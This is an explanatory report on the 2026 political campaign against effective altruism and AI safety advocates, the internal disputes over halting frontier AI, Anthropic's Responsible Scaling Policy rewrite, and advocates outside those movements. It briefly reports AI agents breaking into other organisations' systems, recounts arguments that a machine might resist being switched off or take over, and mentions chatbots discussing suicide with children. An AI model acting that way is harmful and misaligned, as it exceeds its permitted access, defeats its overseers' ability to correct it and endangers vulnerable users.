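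Trump responded on Monday 14 September by phoning Jensen Huang, head of the chip maker Nvidia, who was on stage at a conference in Los Angeles. He said "The robots will not be taking over" and called the whole thing a hoax (Scribner, 2026, *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*). On his social network, he compared fear of AI to his impeachments and to claims that Russia had interfered in his election. He added that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong president.

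Probably on the same day, the Pentagon used the X account of its chief technology officer, Emil Michael, to post a picture of Trump saluting with the words "Americanism, not effective altruism". Michael then told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from "a deep-rooted ideology that is pretty dystopian". Peter Singer thinks this interview was the first time anyone publicly claimed that effective altruism was behind Amodei's call for a slowdown. In another post, the Pentagon promised that the United States would never be an effective-altruist country. On 17 September, Gold (2026) reported in Semafor's *Behind the Trump administration’s pro-AI meme campaign* that the administration was casting effective altruists as the enemy.

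Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officer of Palantir, which sells data software to the military, made a fuller argument that week in The Free Press, an American online magazine. According to The Free Press Journal, he called effective altruism the ideology behind the AI safety movement and accused its followers of trying to take control of AI away from ordinary Americans. He cited Bankman-Fried, who had said he would give away his fortune to protect humanity while he was stealing from his customers, as a warning that the movement's language can disguise self-interest. The language of any cause that attracts money can do the same, but Coxon is a poor example because he had just given up his job and publicly accused his employer.

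The memo began circulating in the White House the following week. *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) described it on 24 September, after Axios obtained it. Its author was a political adviser to Trump who does not work for the White House, so the memo isn't a statement of government policy. It claimed that effective altruism had "built the AI-doom pipeline". It named Dario and Daniela Amodei among the people who built the movement's network, and called the family's ties to it, including Daniela's marriage to Holden Karnofsky, "the Anthropic knot". The memo also covered abortion, veganism and rights for digital minds, but didn't directly connect these to Dario Amodei. He and his sister both say they are not effective altruists.

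### Foreigners, elites, cartels and China

These attacks contain four separate arguments, which deserve separate answers.

The memo is mostly about loyalty. It says the movement puts "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families, future hypothetical people over the living". A person close to the administration told Axios that Amodei embodied a "globalist" approach to innovation that conflicts with putting America first.

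This is partly true. An effective altruist who follows GiveWell's advice will usually send money to poor countries instead of Ohio, because a dollar saves more lives there. They would send it to Ohio if that saved more lives, so they are indifferent to nationality, not biased towards foreigners. Someone who thinks governments owe more to their own citizens can still reasonably object to officials who reason like this. But the objection has little to do with AI safety. An AI that killed everyone would kill Americans too, and people can want to prevent that without sharing effective altruists' views on nationality or animal welfare.

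Hegseth and Sankar also objected to an unelected few making decisions for everyone else. Critics on the left say much the same. *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* (Gyauch-Lewis, 2026), published in The New Republic, argued that Silicon Valley's elite embraced the movement because it justified the oligarchy they wanted to build. It is reasonable to worry when a handful of executives decide how fast to develop a technology that could affect everybody, but that is a reason for Congress to make the decision. A law requiring audits would shift some of the executives' power to officials whom voters can remove.

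The complaint about a cartel is economic, and Dossier, a newsletter that supports the administration, made it at length. It argued that large companies can afford to follow safety rules and small ones may not be able to, so the leading companies would "pull the ladder up behind them" by asking for regulation. It also argued that outside evaluators would not restrain the leading companies, because the evaluators belong to the same San Francisco circle. According to the newsletter, Vice President JD Vance asked why the biggest companies were begging for regulation and said their campaign might be a "Trojan horse".

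Lawmakers should take this argument seriously, and it does not depend on anyone's ties to effective altruism. A bill's drafters can partly answer it by applying the rules only to the largest developers, as SB 1047 and its successors did. The complaint about evaluators also has some basis, since Engels had just moved from DeepMind to METR, and the same donor supports many of the groups that examine AI companies. But large companies are on both sides. Dossier lists Nvidia, Palantir, Microsoft and Meta among its allies against doomers or against limits on open models, and Nvidia earns more when its customers build faster.

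The cartel argument also fits badly with the picture of effective altruists as fanatics. If Amodei wants a slowdown to protect Anthropic's profits, his beliefs about the far future don't explain much, and profit may not explain much if he sincerely expects a catastrophe. A person can have both motives, and Sankar's comparison with Bankman-Fried suggests he thinks many people do. But critics who switch between these explanations as it suits them can dismiss any proposal from an AI company, whatever its merits.

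The administration's main argument was about competition with China. According to Scribner, officials argued that the view of AI safety associated with effective altruism would put America at risk of falling behind. The newsletter Dossier says a slowdown would amount to "unilateral disarmament". It also criticizes Amodei for wanting a deal with China, which it likens to the Paris climate agreement. A deal that bound both countries would not be unilateral, so the newsletter's concern must be that China would sign and then cheat, or that America would slow down first and wait for a deal that never came.

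That concern is serious. Singer, who supports controls on AI, concedes that no company or country wants to be left behind and that nobody has solved this problem. Whether a slowdown is wise depends on how likely China is to cheat, how easily inspectors could detect cheating, and how dangerous it would be to continue. An official who thought the risk of losing control of AI was negligible would refuse even a small delay, while one who put it at 10 per cent might accept considerable Chinese competition. Effective altruists have no settled position that favours China, and many of them, along with Anthropic, have supported limits on selling it advanced chips.

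### Why effective altruism was a useful opponent

Trump doesn't have to mention effective altruism to claim that AI risk is a hoax, but the claim implies that somebody is behind the hoax. In its slogan, the Pentagon named a group that most voters had never heard of.

Forlini reported that the administration wanted to prevent AI regulation partly because it feared falling behind China and worried that slower AI development would bring down the stock market, which AI companies had been supporting. In her interpretation, opponents of regulation attacked effective altruism to discredit the wider anxiety about AI before it could lead to laws. She called the movement a "textbook political target" for Trump because its members are mostly left-leaning, highly educated and easy to portray as out of touch. Some have also advocated open borders.

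Curi and Caputo emphasised Amodei himself. Their sources said Trump's allies saw him as an easy foil because of his politics and his focus on safety, with midterm elections approaching. Personal dislike seems to have played a part. Months earlier, when Anthropic's staff asked whether Amodei could meet the president, officials advised against it because, one said, "Dario's a little too weird" for Trump. Singer suggests the administration may also have singled out Anthropic because of its refusal in February.

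These accounts rely on anonymous sources or on the writers' own judgement, but the timing supports them. Effective altruists had funded AI safety work for more than a decade, and Sacks had complained about it in 2025 without starting a government campaign. The campaign began within days of Amodei's essay. Officials concerned mainly about the movement's ethics would have had little apparent reason to wait until its supposed followers asked for a slowdown. The memo's title also supports these accounts. According to Singer, it describes the memo as opposition research, which political campaigns gather to damage a rival.

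### What the administration did about AI safety

While officials were attacking people who worried about AI, the government was also taking some precautions. On 2 June Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which called for a voluntary framework for government and industry to evaluate frontier models together. Ten days later the Commerce Department required Anthropic to keep its new models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, from all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. In response, Anthropic switched both models off for all its customers. The government lifted the restriction on 30 June.

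This was a harsher intervention than anything in California's SB 53, which gives the state no power to stop a model's release. It doesn't necessarily contradict calling AI risk a hoax. Mythos Preview, an earlier model in the same family, was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that Anthropic had given it to only about 50 partners. An official could fear that foreign governments or criminals might misuse such a tool and still think it absurd that a machine would take over by itself. But Trump's denial was broader, since he also said AI needed no guardrail except a strong president.

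On 29 September, five days after Axios described the memo, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, and that Trump promised to name somebody to oversee it. Trump called the accord "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it.

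The accord omits the slowdown that was Amodei's central request, but its outside auditing is similar to the monitoring he had asked for. The FRONTIER Act, which critics link to effective altruists, would require such auditing by law. The administration evidently accepted the idea when it was voluntary and came from the president. This suggests that officials cared more about who would control the rules, and whether anyone could enforce them, than about where the idea came from.

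### The replies

Singer at first thought the Pentagon's slogan was satire. In his newspaper column, he asked how an administration that had created a Department of Government Efficiency could object to a movement for helping people efficiently. He complained that Michael never explained what was dystopian about altruism. He also said the memo exaggerated his importance and repeated his most controversial views on other subjects without showing that those views had influenced the movement.

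Singer says he has never been an AI doomer, and he has often said that some effective altruists pay too much attention to extinction. But he no longer considers AI risk a distant problem. In AP's *Peter Singer, a champion of effective altruism, brings his giving movement*, he called it "a complete mischaracterization" to say that the movement is all about AI safety and slowing down AI.

Singer's other reply, *The critics of the effective altruism movement don’t understand it* (2026), partly supports the administration's account of events. In it, he credits effective altruists with having "inspired leaders at AI labs" to call for a slower pace. Michael had claimed much the same on Fox News, though he and Singer disagree about whether the call was a good idea.

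Singer defends the movement on its record. Effective altruists warned a decade ago that AI might not do what people wanted, and in 2026 agents made by OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems. People who predicted a problem correctly deserve more attention when they predict a worse one, but this evidence isn't conclusive, because an AI that breaks into a company during a test is still a long way from one that ends humanity. Singer also contrasts the lives effective altruists have saved with the deaths he attributes to the administration's cuts in foreign aid. That is a good answer to people who call the movement inhumane, but it has no bearing on whether Congress should regulate AI.

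The Economist called effective altruism the century's biggest idea but was more critical of it. Its editorial, reprinted by Hindustan Times, said that critics of AI doomerism find it easier "to play the nerd than the ball". It rejected the charge of fanaticism as too crude and praised the movement for predicting how fast AI would progress. But it warned that nobody can reliably calculate what will be best for billions of people, let alone trillions who may live in the future. It said that small errors in such calculations can lead to terrible conclusions, and that a tiny chance of extinction can outweigh the needs of everyone alive.

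Effective altruists fear that a powerful machine will pursue a single wrong objective. The Economist's editorial turned this argument against the movement, saying that everyone should worry about a small group of powerful people doing the same, particularly if they think only they can be trusted with AI. This is a more careful version of what Hegseth and Sankar said about unelected elites. The criticism applies best to effective altruists who build AI, and much less to those who ask governments to supervise the companies.

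By November the New York Post had called effective altruism a "wacky cult" and the Daily Caller had called it "The AI Doomsday Cartel". The Centre for Effective Altruism chose to explain itself rather than fight back. Its head, Zachary Robinson, told AFP in an interview published by Khaleej Times on 9 November that effective altruists' ideas are "just strange enough that people genuinely misinterpret them sometimes". He said that people were now curious about the movement and that it could better explain how it handles hard questions.

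Sjir Hoeijmakers, who runs Giving What We Can, thought it was good that effective altruism has no leader, although this means that "sometimes the story doesn't get told". Having no leader also makes the movement easy to attack. The memo's author could choose Amodei to represent it, and no one had the authority to reject that choice on the movement's behalf.

Hegseth, who had introduced the phrase "defective altruism", was by then in political trouble for other reasons. His critics were angry about his purge of senior officers and his politicisation of the armed forces. Brooks and colleagues report that Democrats won the midterm elections by a landslide, and that on 10 November House Republicans blocked an attempt to impeach him.

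## What do people within these communities disagree about?

Effective altruists and rationalists do not share one programme, so it matters who is chosen to represent them in the White House memo. Its main target, Dario Amodei, runs a company that builds frontier AI, while Eliezer Yudkowsky wants governments to forbid such work worldwide. People in the two communities also disagree about how likely a catastrophe is, whether an AI company may drop a safety promise, and whether effective altruism should concentrate on AI at all.

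### Should governments halt frontier AI?

MIRI's fullest case for a halt is *If anyone builds it, everyone dies*, a book that Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the institute's president, published in September 2025. They argue that developers don't write down a modern system's goals but adjust billions of numbers until it behaves well in training, and that nobody can read those numbers well enough to predict what goals it will have later. They compare this to natural selection, which favoured people who had many children, yet people invented contraception. A process that rewards one behaviour can therefore produce a creature with different goals. The rest of their argument resembles Bostrom's. They say a superintelligence with the wrong goals would win any fight over the resources humans live on, and its makers would get no second chance.

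Two months later, MIRI's governance team published a draft treaty based on this conclusion. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), the United States and China would sign first and other countries could join. The treaty would ban any training run above 10²⁴ operations. By 2025 developers had trained about 30 models with more than ten times that much computing, starting with GPT-4, so the ban would stop companies from training anything like today's leading systems again. California's SB 1047 would have imposed only safety duties on developers, at a threshold a hundred times higher.

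MIRI wants to enforce the ban mainly by controlling chips, because they are easier to track than software. Nvidia designs most AI chips, and TSMC makes them on machines that only ASML builds. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would have to move the hardware into a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost very roughly $500,000 in total in 2025, and a well-funded university laboratory owns about that much computing power.

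The treaty would also restrict research, since a better algorithm can do the same work with less computing power. Scientists could still develop AI for narrow purposes such as medical diagnosis, but governments could forbid work on more efficient training methods or faster AI chips. This is probably the most intrusive part of the plan, because it would make some computer science research illegal, as American law once did with some nuclear physics research.

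Yudkowsky had proposed threatening airstrikes on forbidden data centres in his TIME article, and the treaty keeps a more cautious version of that threat. Countries could use force against a facility that was developing superintelligence, but only in an emergency or after trying everything else. They would have to explain their reasons publicly and stop using force once the forbidden work ended.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues concede in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2026) that the political will for such a treaty does not yet exist. MIRI expects governments to begin with smaller steps, such as warning each other about major training runs, which many opponents of a halt could support. Yudkowsky, however, called anything short of an effective treaty "a sad little consolation prize on the way to death" in an interview quoted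 in The Decoder's *"If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" researchers warn*.

William MacAskill, one of effective altruism's founders, reviewed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* unfavourably. He thought a halt to AI development was extremely unlikely and could do harm if governments handled it badly. He argued that if only the leading companies stopped, slower ones would catch up, and the race might have more competitors when it resumed. Rob Bensinger of MIRI responded in *A Reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). In the comments, MacAskill explained that he wants governments and companies to try many measures that each help a little, which he calls an "everything and the kitchen sink" approach. He supports monitoring large collections of chips, and wants to slow AI development once AI systems can do AI research themselves.

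MacAskill currently leans towards thinking faster progress is mildly good. Companies can improve software faster than they can build chip factories. If AI learns to improve itself while chips are still scarce, the shortage will limit how much it can improve, and society will have had an earlier warning. He admits he keeps changing his mind about this. Another commenter asked how a collection of small measures could delay superintelligence by decades or make it safe, and MacAskill doesn't really answer that in his list.

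In *I enjoyed most of IABIED*, Buck Shlegeris (2025), who runs Redwood Research, is sympathetic to the claim that everyone would die if somebody built superintelligence with current techniques in a world like today's. But he thinks superintelligence may arrive decades from now, after researchers have had years of practice with powerful but weaker systems. Yudkowsky and Soares are confident that these differences won't save us, and Shlegeris complains that their book offers almost no justification for this. He thinks the period before superintelligence will offer many chances to reduce the risk, partly because weaker AI could help with safety research. One reader compared that hope to getting from alchemy to a successful first Moon landing in about three years.

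Nobody can test either forecast yet. Shlegeris and MIRI agree on more than their argument suggests. He says companies should have to show that the chance of extinction is extremely low, but are not on track to do so. He would recommend the book to the public even though he rejects its thesis.

People in these communities know each other's work well and still misread each other. Bensinger, who works at MIRI, wrote that MacAskill was more or less telling governments to sit back and let superintelligence happen. Shlegeris called this "a ridiculous straw man", and Bensinger conceded that he had been overconfident. He then listed points on which MacAskill seemed to agree with MIRI, including that governments should get very involved and that the companies were wildly irresponsible. If someone at MIRI can be so wrong about what a founder of effective altruism wants, legislators are unlikely to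 learn much about a person's policies from the label "effective altruist".

The two sides also disagree about how to persuade people. Scott Alexander, a well-known rationalist writer, observed in Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* that each side thinks its sincere opinion is also the better publicity. Those who favour gradual measures want to stay on good terms with universities, companies and officials. MIRI thinks the public is tired of cautious language and might respond to a blunt warning.

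MacAskill described a drawback of the blunt approach. He once tried to interest someone in AI safety who could have doubled philanthropic spending on it. This person took the risk of an AI takeover very seriously, but thought "AI safety" meant stopping AI, and considered that a dumb idea. MacAskill guessed that Yudkowsky's TIME article was largely responsible. This is only one anecdote, but it shows that some effective altruists also suffer when people confuse them with MIRI.

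### Should safety-minded people build frontier AI?

Anthropic's founders argued that careful people should be among those building the most powerful systems. The argument is more convincing if a careful company would stop when it couldn't make its models safe. In September 2023 Anthropic adopted a Responsible Scaling Policy, under which it would pause training or delay a release if its safeguards were inadequate for its models' abilities. In October 2024 it revised the policy but kept what its announcement on the Effective Altruism Forum called "our commitment not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards".

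On 24 February 2026 the company dropped that commitment. Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons:

- Its tests could not show clearly whether a model had become dangerous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But the tests were too weak to show that the risk was high, and longer laboratory studies finished only after more powerful models had come out.
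- Governments had acted slowly and now cared more about competitiveness and growth.
- Some of the safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve. RAND had found that protecting a model from the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

Anthropic now publishes one list of measures it plans to take whatever its rivals do, and another it recommends for the whole industry. It sets itself public but nonbinding goals and reports on the risks from its models every three to six months. Outside experts must review some of these reports. The company has kept revising the policy, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect in July.

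Holden Karnofsky, who led the February rewrite, said in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that the old rules had begun to distort Anthropic's judgement. Staff felt enormous pressure to find that a model hadn't crossed one of the higher danger thresholds, because the company might have to stop work for years if it had. He didn't think they had made any unreasonable decisions, but he wanted to remove the pressure. He also expected that pausing alone would achieve little, because some rivals would treat it as an opportunity and, without clear evidence of danger, the public would think Anthropic was raising a false alarm. He could still imagine a future in which pausing alone was the best way to raise the alarm, but he opposed promising it in advance.

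GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* likewise gives the perverse incentive as one of the main justifications for the change. The incentive is a good argument against the old policy, but it is also an argument against relying on companies to regulate themselves. A company that grades its own models has a reason to be lenient whenever a bad grade would hurt the company. An outside auditor with legal powers would face less of that pressure. Karnofsky accepts at least part of this, since he agrees that "we can't leave this up to the companies".

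Many rationalists were angry when Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy. Oliver Habryka, who runs the organisation behind LessWrong, wrote in the LessWrong comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Ruben Bloom had been assured in 2022 that Anthropic would not push forward the frontier of AI. Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Bloom saw the rewrite as the second such promise to collapse under competition. Yudkowsky said he would feel betrayed if he had ever had "the faintest, tiniest credence" in the policy. On the LessWrong copy of *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a reader who wanted to give him credit for his distrust asked where he had expressed it in advance.

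Karnofsky replied that Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy, and that he had seen few specifics about who had promised what. But he accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it would pause on its own. The older version of the policy gave some support to both sides. It allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor had gone ahead, or was about to, without equivalent protection. But as Mowshowitz points out, Anthropic is now willing to cross a danger threshold first. That is a big change, and people who took jobs at Anthropic because of the earlier wording have a fair complaint.

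Not all the critics wanted Anthropic to keep the old policy. Habryka called it "obviously unworkable" and thought the company was right to abandon it, but that people should still hold it to account for breaking a promise. He would prefer Anthropic to stop building more powerful models and to campaign for a pause. Mowshowitz thought it more honest to drop the commitment openly than to break it quietly later. David Dalrymple, an AI safety researcher, went further and said that in 2026 racing was the right move for most people now alive, as well as for profit.

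Another commenter thought LessWrong was being too polite about money, because Amodei would probably become a billionaire when Anthropic went public, and so in effect would Karnofsky, who is married to Daniela Amodei. Their financial interest is a good reason to check their arguments carefully, but the argument about perverse incentives would be just as strong if someone with no shares had made it.

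Habryka and Karnofsky also drew opposite lessons about strategy. Habryka estimated in the LessWrong comments that about 60 per cent of the AI safety community's talent and funding had gone into testing models and persuading companies to make conditional promises. He and others had wanted to ask governments for direct limits on computing power. Karnofsky had seen almost no political support for such limits. His assessment looks a little dated since Amodei called for a slowdown that September, although Amodei was asking companies to slow down together.

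### How likely is a catastrophe, and how soon?

Surveys of people who work on AI risk usually report a median, which hides how widely their views differ. In 2021 Bensinger asked 117 of them how likely it was that the future would be drastically worse than it could have been because humanity did too little technical safety research. The 44 who answered gave a median estimate of 20 per cent and a mean of 30 per cent. For the same outcome caused by AI systems failing to do what their operators intended, the median was 30 per cent and the mean 40 per cent. The means are higher because some respondents gave far higher estimates than the rest.

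In another 2021 survey, by Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett, respondents disagreed considerably about which kind of catastrophe was most likely, and most were very unsure of their own estimates. Both surveys were done before ChatGPT's release. The February 2026 survey of safety leaders used a different question, so the three surveys can't show whether opinion has changed.

The views of well-known individuals give a better idea of the range:

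- Yudkowsky and Soares are close to certain of extinction if anyone builds superintelligence with current methods.
- Mowshowitz, in his *Book Review* on LessWrong, agrees with them except that he would add "probably".
- Paul Christiano's 2023 estimate for a deadly AI takeover was 10 to 20 per cent.
- MacAskill has put existential risk from AI at 1 to 10 per cent, but considers anything from 1 to 40 per cent compatible with his approach.

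Lawfare notes that Yudkowsky and Soares spend little time forecasting how quickly AI will advance, although they are confident about how it will end. Jacob Coxon was more specific in his resignation post, which referred to the years before 2030. According to Karnofsky, Anthropic's leaders thought in February that their models had a reasonable chance of crossing the higher danger thresholds within two years.

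People in these communities also disagree about how fast progress will be once AI can do all AI research. MacAskill's best guess is that companies would then make three to five years' worth of progress in one year. He puts the chance of a much larger jump at 10 to 20 per cent, and thinks this view may explain why he is more optimistic than some of his colleagues. Slower progress would leave more time to notice a dangerous system and correct it.

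A person's estimate of the risk doesn't determine which policy they support. Bensinger said that whether people supported government action mattered much more to MIRI than whether they put the risk at 20 to 50 per cent or higher. Someone who puts it at 20 per cent may want a halt if they think nothing else will work, while someone who puts it at 40 per cent may prefer smaller measures that they expect to halve it.

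### Open models and party politics

These communities also disagree about open models, a dispute that SB 1047 never resolved. A developer that publishes a model's weights (the numbers adjusted in training) can't take them back, so many AI safety advocates want companies to keep the weights of dangerous models secret. Others worry that this leaves too much power with a few companies. Vitalik Buterin, a large donor to MIRI, favours open and decentralised technology that helps people defend themselves. MacAskill says in his reply that efforts to prevent an AI takeover shouldn't make it easier for a few humans to seize power, though he doesn't address open weights.

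Some rationalists also doubted the evidence of danger. In 2023 the LessWrong writer 1a3orn examined the research behind warnings that open models would help bioterrorists, and complained that much of it didn't compare a model's help with what people could already find on the internet. RAND made that comparison in a study published in January 2024 and found no significant difference in the quality of attack plans, but the models it tested were much weaker than today's. The case for keeping the strongest models closed is better than it was in 2023, because in 2026 Anthropic could no longer show that the biological risk from its own models was low.

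Advocates are also divided about party politics. Passing laws requires legislators' support, which is a reason to back candidates. But Carrick Flynn's defeat in Oregon showed that money may not be enough, and the spending gave opponents something to attack. Because the movement's members mostly lean left, their involvement also risks making AI safety look like a Democratic cause. When David Sacks accused the campaign group Humans First of being part of an effective altruist plot to turn conservatives against AI, a conservative effective altruist wanted the movement to fight back harder. Others thought that fair-minded outsiders would defend it more persuasively, and that its members should focus on earning those outsiders' respect.

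### Should AI dominate effective altruism?

In 2025 the careers charity 80,000 Hours announced that it would put most of its new effort into helping people work on the transition to artificial general intelligence, which it thought might arrive by 2030. It kept its older advice on other causes online. Many effective altruists had chosen their careers with its help, so the decision affected the movement more than a similar one by a research group would have. Forethought, an Oxford organisation, made a similar change. It used to pay doctoral students from many fields to study how to do the most good, and now concentrates on preparing for superintelligence.

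Members who work on causes other than AI safety have complained that effective altruism offers them less and less. Someone who has spent ten years in global health, perhaps on the movement's own advice, may agree that AI is the most important problem and still have no good reason to start again. At effective altruism conferences they now meet many people who can't help with their work, and a few who look down on it. They might learn more at a global health conference. Some members now send newcomers to the charity Probably Good for general careers advice.

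Others reply that funding for other causes is growing. Coefficient Giving added $175 million for 2026 to the $100 million it was already providing to GiveWell. Of 148 jobs that Probably Good listed over four days, only ten were explicitly in AI safety. Both sides may be right, since large charities can receive more money while individual researchers find fewer fellowships and fewer people to talk to.

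Effective altruists' formula for comparing causes also partly supports the complaint. The funders that Manifund lists expect to give about $1.85 billion to AI safety in 2026, so another million dollars would raise spending by about 0.05 per cent. AI could still come first if the danger is large and near enough, but neglect is a much weaker reason for choosing it than it was in 2010.

One sceptic pointed out that AI safety should be the top priority only if the risk falls within a certain range. If a catastrophe is very unlikely, money would do more good against pandemics or nuclear war. If it is almost certain and nobody can prevent it, effective altruists might do more good by improving the lives of people and animals now. Greater pessimism about AI therefore does not always make work on it more worthwhile. But the range could be wide, and most of the estimates above probably fall inside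 it.

### Insiders who want AI sooner

Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil worked at Epoch AI, which effective altruist donors fund. In April 2025 they announced Mechanize, a company that builds simulated workplaces in which AI systems can learn to do human jobs. Its stated goal is to automate the whole economy. Some of Epoch's supporters were dismayed that people they had thought of as allies were using their expertise to speed up AI development.

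The founders argue that automation would make people enormously richer and that faster medical progress would save many who are alive today. Besiroglu and Erdil said that spring that fully human-level AI was probably about 30 years away. They have also criticised Yudkowsky and Soares for telling a story that nobody could disprove before it was too late.

The argument about lives can be answered in the movement's own terms, by comparing expected deaths. About 60 million people die each year. Even on the very generous assumption that advanced AI would prevent all those deaths, a year's delay would mean 60 million deaths, while extinction would kill about 8 billion people, counting only those alive now. The delay would therefore be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points, because 60 million is 0.75 per cent of 8 billion. Someone who thinks the risk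 is tiny, or that delay wouldn't reduce it, can side with Mechanize without caring any less about other people.

These disagreements lead to different positions on three concrete policies:

| Policy | In favour | Opposed or doubtful |
|---|---|---|
| An international halt to frontier training | MIRI; Habryka, who wants Anthropic to campaign for a pause | MacAskill, who thinks it very unlikely and possibly harmful; Shlegeris, who prefers gradual measures; Mechanize's founders |
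| Government monitoring of AI chips | MIRI, for anything above 16 H100s; MacAskill, in general terms | Shlegeris, who dislikes the book's proposal to restrict clusters of perhaps eight chips |
| A binding promise by one company to pause | LessWrong critics who had relied on Anthropic's earlier policy | Karnofsky, who thinks it distorts judgement; Yudkowsky, who never expected Anthropic to keep it |

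## Who argues for AI safety from outside them?

Many supporters of AI safety laws have never been effective altruists or rationalists. Some expect AI to kill everyone if companies carry on as they are, while others worry about jobs, children or the power of technology firms. If they reached these views on their own, effective altruists can't have manufactured the concern. But critics say effective altruists recruited some of them, so it matters how each group got involved and who funds it.

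### Hinton, Bengio and Russell

Stuart Russell raised doubts early, asking in the last chapter of the 1995 edition of his AI textbook what would happen if the field succeeded. In 2000 he and Andrew Ng published methods for inferring what someone wants from their behavior. During a sabbatical in Paris in 2013 and 2014, he came to share Wiener's worry about giving a machine a fixed purpose that might be the wrong one. Russell wants machines that are unsure what people want and have to learn it. Bostrom had described the danger that a machine would resist being switched off. Russell's kind of machine would have less reason to resist, because it would treat the attempt as evidence that it was about to do something wrong.

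Until 2023, Geoffrey Hinton thought that AI smarter than people was at least 30 to 50 years away. He was then working at Google on hardware that would use as little energy as a brain, and this led him to notice an advantage of ordinary digital computers. Thousands of copies of one model can each learn from different data and then combine the changes, so every copy gains what all of them have learned. People have to explain things to each other in words, which is far slower. He concluded that digital intelligence might be better than biological intelligence. He has since estimated a 10 to 20 per cent chance that AI will wipe out humanity within about 30 years. He wants governments to make companies use much more of their computing power for safety research.

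Yoshua Bengio changed his mind in the same months, after using ChatGPT. He had expected machines to take decades longer to reach that command of language. He wrote that he worried about his children and grandchild, and that it was hard to accept that his life's work might be dangerous. In 2025 he founded LawZero, a Montreal charity trying to build AI that explains and predicts but has no goals of its own. Such an AI resembles the "tool" that Holden Karnofsky proposed in 2012.

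Effective altruist donors have supported two of these three scientists. Open Philanthropy paid for Russell's centre at Berkeley, gave Bengio's institute $2.4 million for safety research in 2017, and helped to fund LawZero. But Russell warned about superintelligence in a newspaper article in 2014, two years before his centre opened. Bengio came to share this concern only six years after the first grant, which suggests that the grant did not buy his opinion.

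### Company employees

On 28 July 2026, about two weeks after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*. By the next day it had more than 1,200 signatures (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The signatories feared that once AI could do AI research, its abilities would grow too fast for people to understand or control. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They asked only for a means of slowing down later, though the Stanford Review described the statement as a call to slow down.

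Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces a count of signatories by employer, using staff numbers from LinkedIn. About 9.8 per cent of Anthropic's staff had signed the letter, compared with 3.3 per cent at OpenAI and 1.9 per cent at Google DeepMind. Anthropic has the closest ties to effective altruism, so this gives critics some support. But more than half of the signatories worked elsewhere. One was Dean Ball, who now works at OpenAI and had accused effective altruists of writing California's SB 1047. He said it would be negligent to have no plan for slowing down.

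The signatories differ widely in their comments, as The Decoder also noted. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote of "a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion". His colleague Vie McCoy hopes for a future with many superintelligences and promised to fight a permanent pause. Nate Soares of MIRI, who did not draft the letter, complained that it was "softpedaling" the danger.

Two nonprofits helped organise the letter, but the signatories' salaries come from companies that a slowdown would affect. Signing was fairly safe because OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. Even so, 267 of the first 1,134 signatories kept their names off the public list, according to a copy that the GitHub user akrolsmir saved that day (*Pacing the Frontier*, 2026).

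Other employees have organised over different harms. More than 1,000 Amazon workers warned about damage to democracy, jobs and the environment (Paoli, 2025, *More than 1,000 Amazon employees sign open letter*). Nearly 1,000 people at Google and OpenAI urged their employers to resist military pressure over surveillance and autonomous weapons (TechRadar, *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*).

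### Churches, unions and parents

The Catholic Church was working on AI ethics before ChatGPT existed. In 2020 the Pontifical Academy for Life, IBM and Microsoft signed the Rome Call for AI Ethics, which calls for AI that is transparent, fair and accountable. In 2024 Pope Francis told G7 leaders that no machine should ever choose to take a human life, and urged a ban on weapons that do so. *Antiqua et Nova*, a Vatican document of January 2025, deals mostly with work, education, relationships and truth, but it also says AI weapons could threaten humanity's survival. Pope Leo XIV said he chose his name partly because Leo XIII defended workers during the industrial revolution.

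The Church pays for this work itself, and its reasons differ greatly from Peter Singer's. It teaches that every person has a dignity that nobody may sacrifice for greater total happiness, and it rejects his views on abortion and infanticide. It is therefore unlikely to be a front for effective altruism. American evangelicals have also campaigned for controls on AI. However, the Future of Life Institute has offered grants for religious projects on AI, so some religious advocacy may depend on its money.

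Trade unions mainly want to protect their members' jobs and pay, and they can support limits on AI without believing in superintelligence. In 2023 Hollywood's writers and actors went on strike and won limits on the use of AI to write scripts or copy performers. The Teamsters union has campaigned for laws to keep human drivers in heavy self-driving lorries, and California's labour federation wants to stop employers from letting software dismiss people. Members' dues pay for most of this work.

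Some parents have taken up AI safety after the death of a child. Megan Garcia sued the chatbot company Character.AI after her 14-year-old son killed himself in 2024. Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in 2025 over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam. These parents want companies to stop chatbots from forming intimate relationships with children or discussing methods of suicide with them. The charity Common Sense Media sponsored a California bill to restrict children's chatbots, but Governor Newsom vetoed it in October 2025.

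### Conservatives

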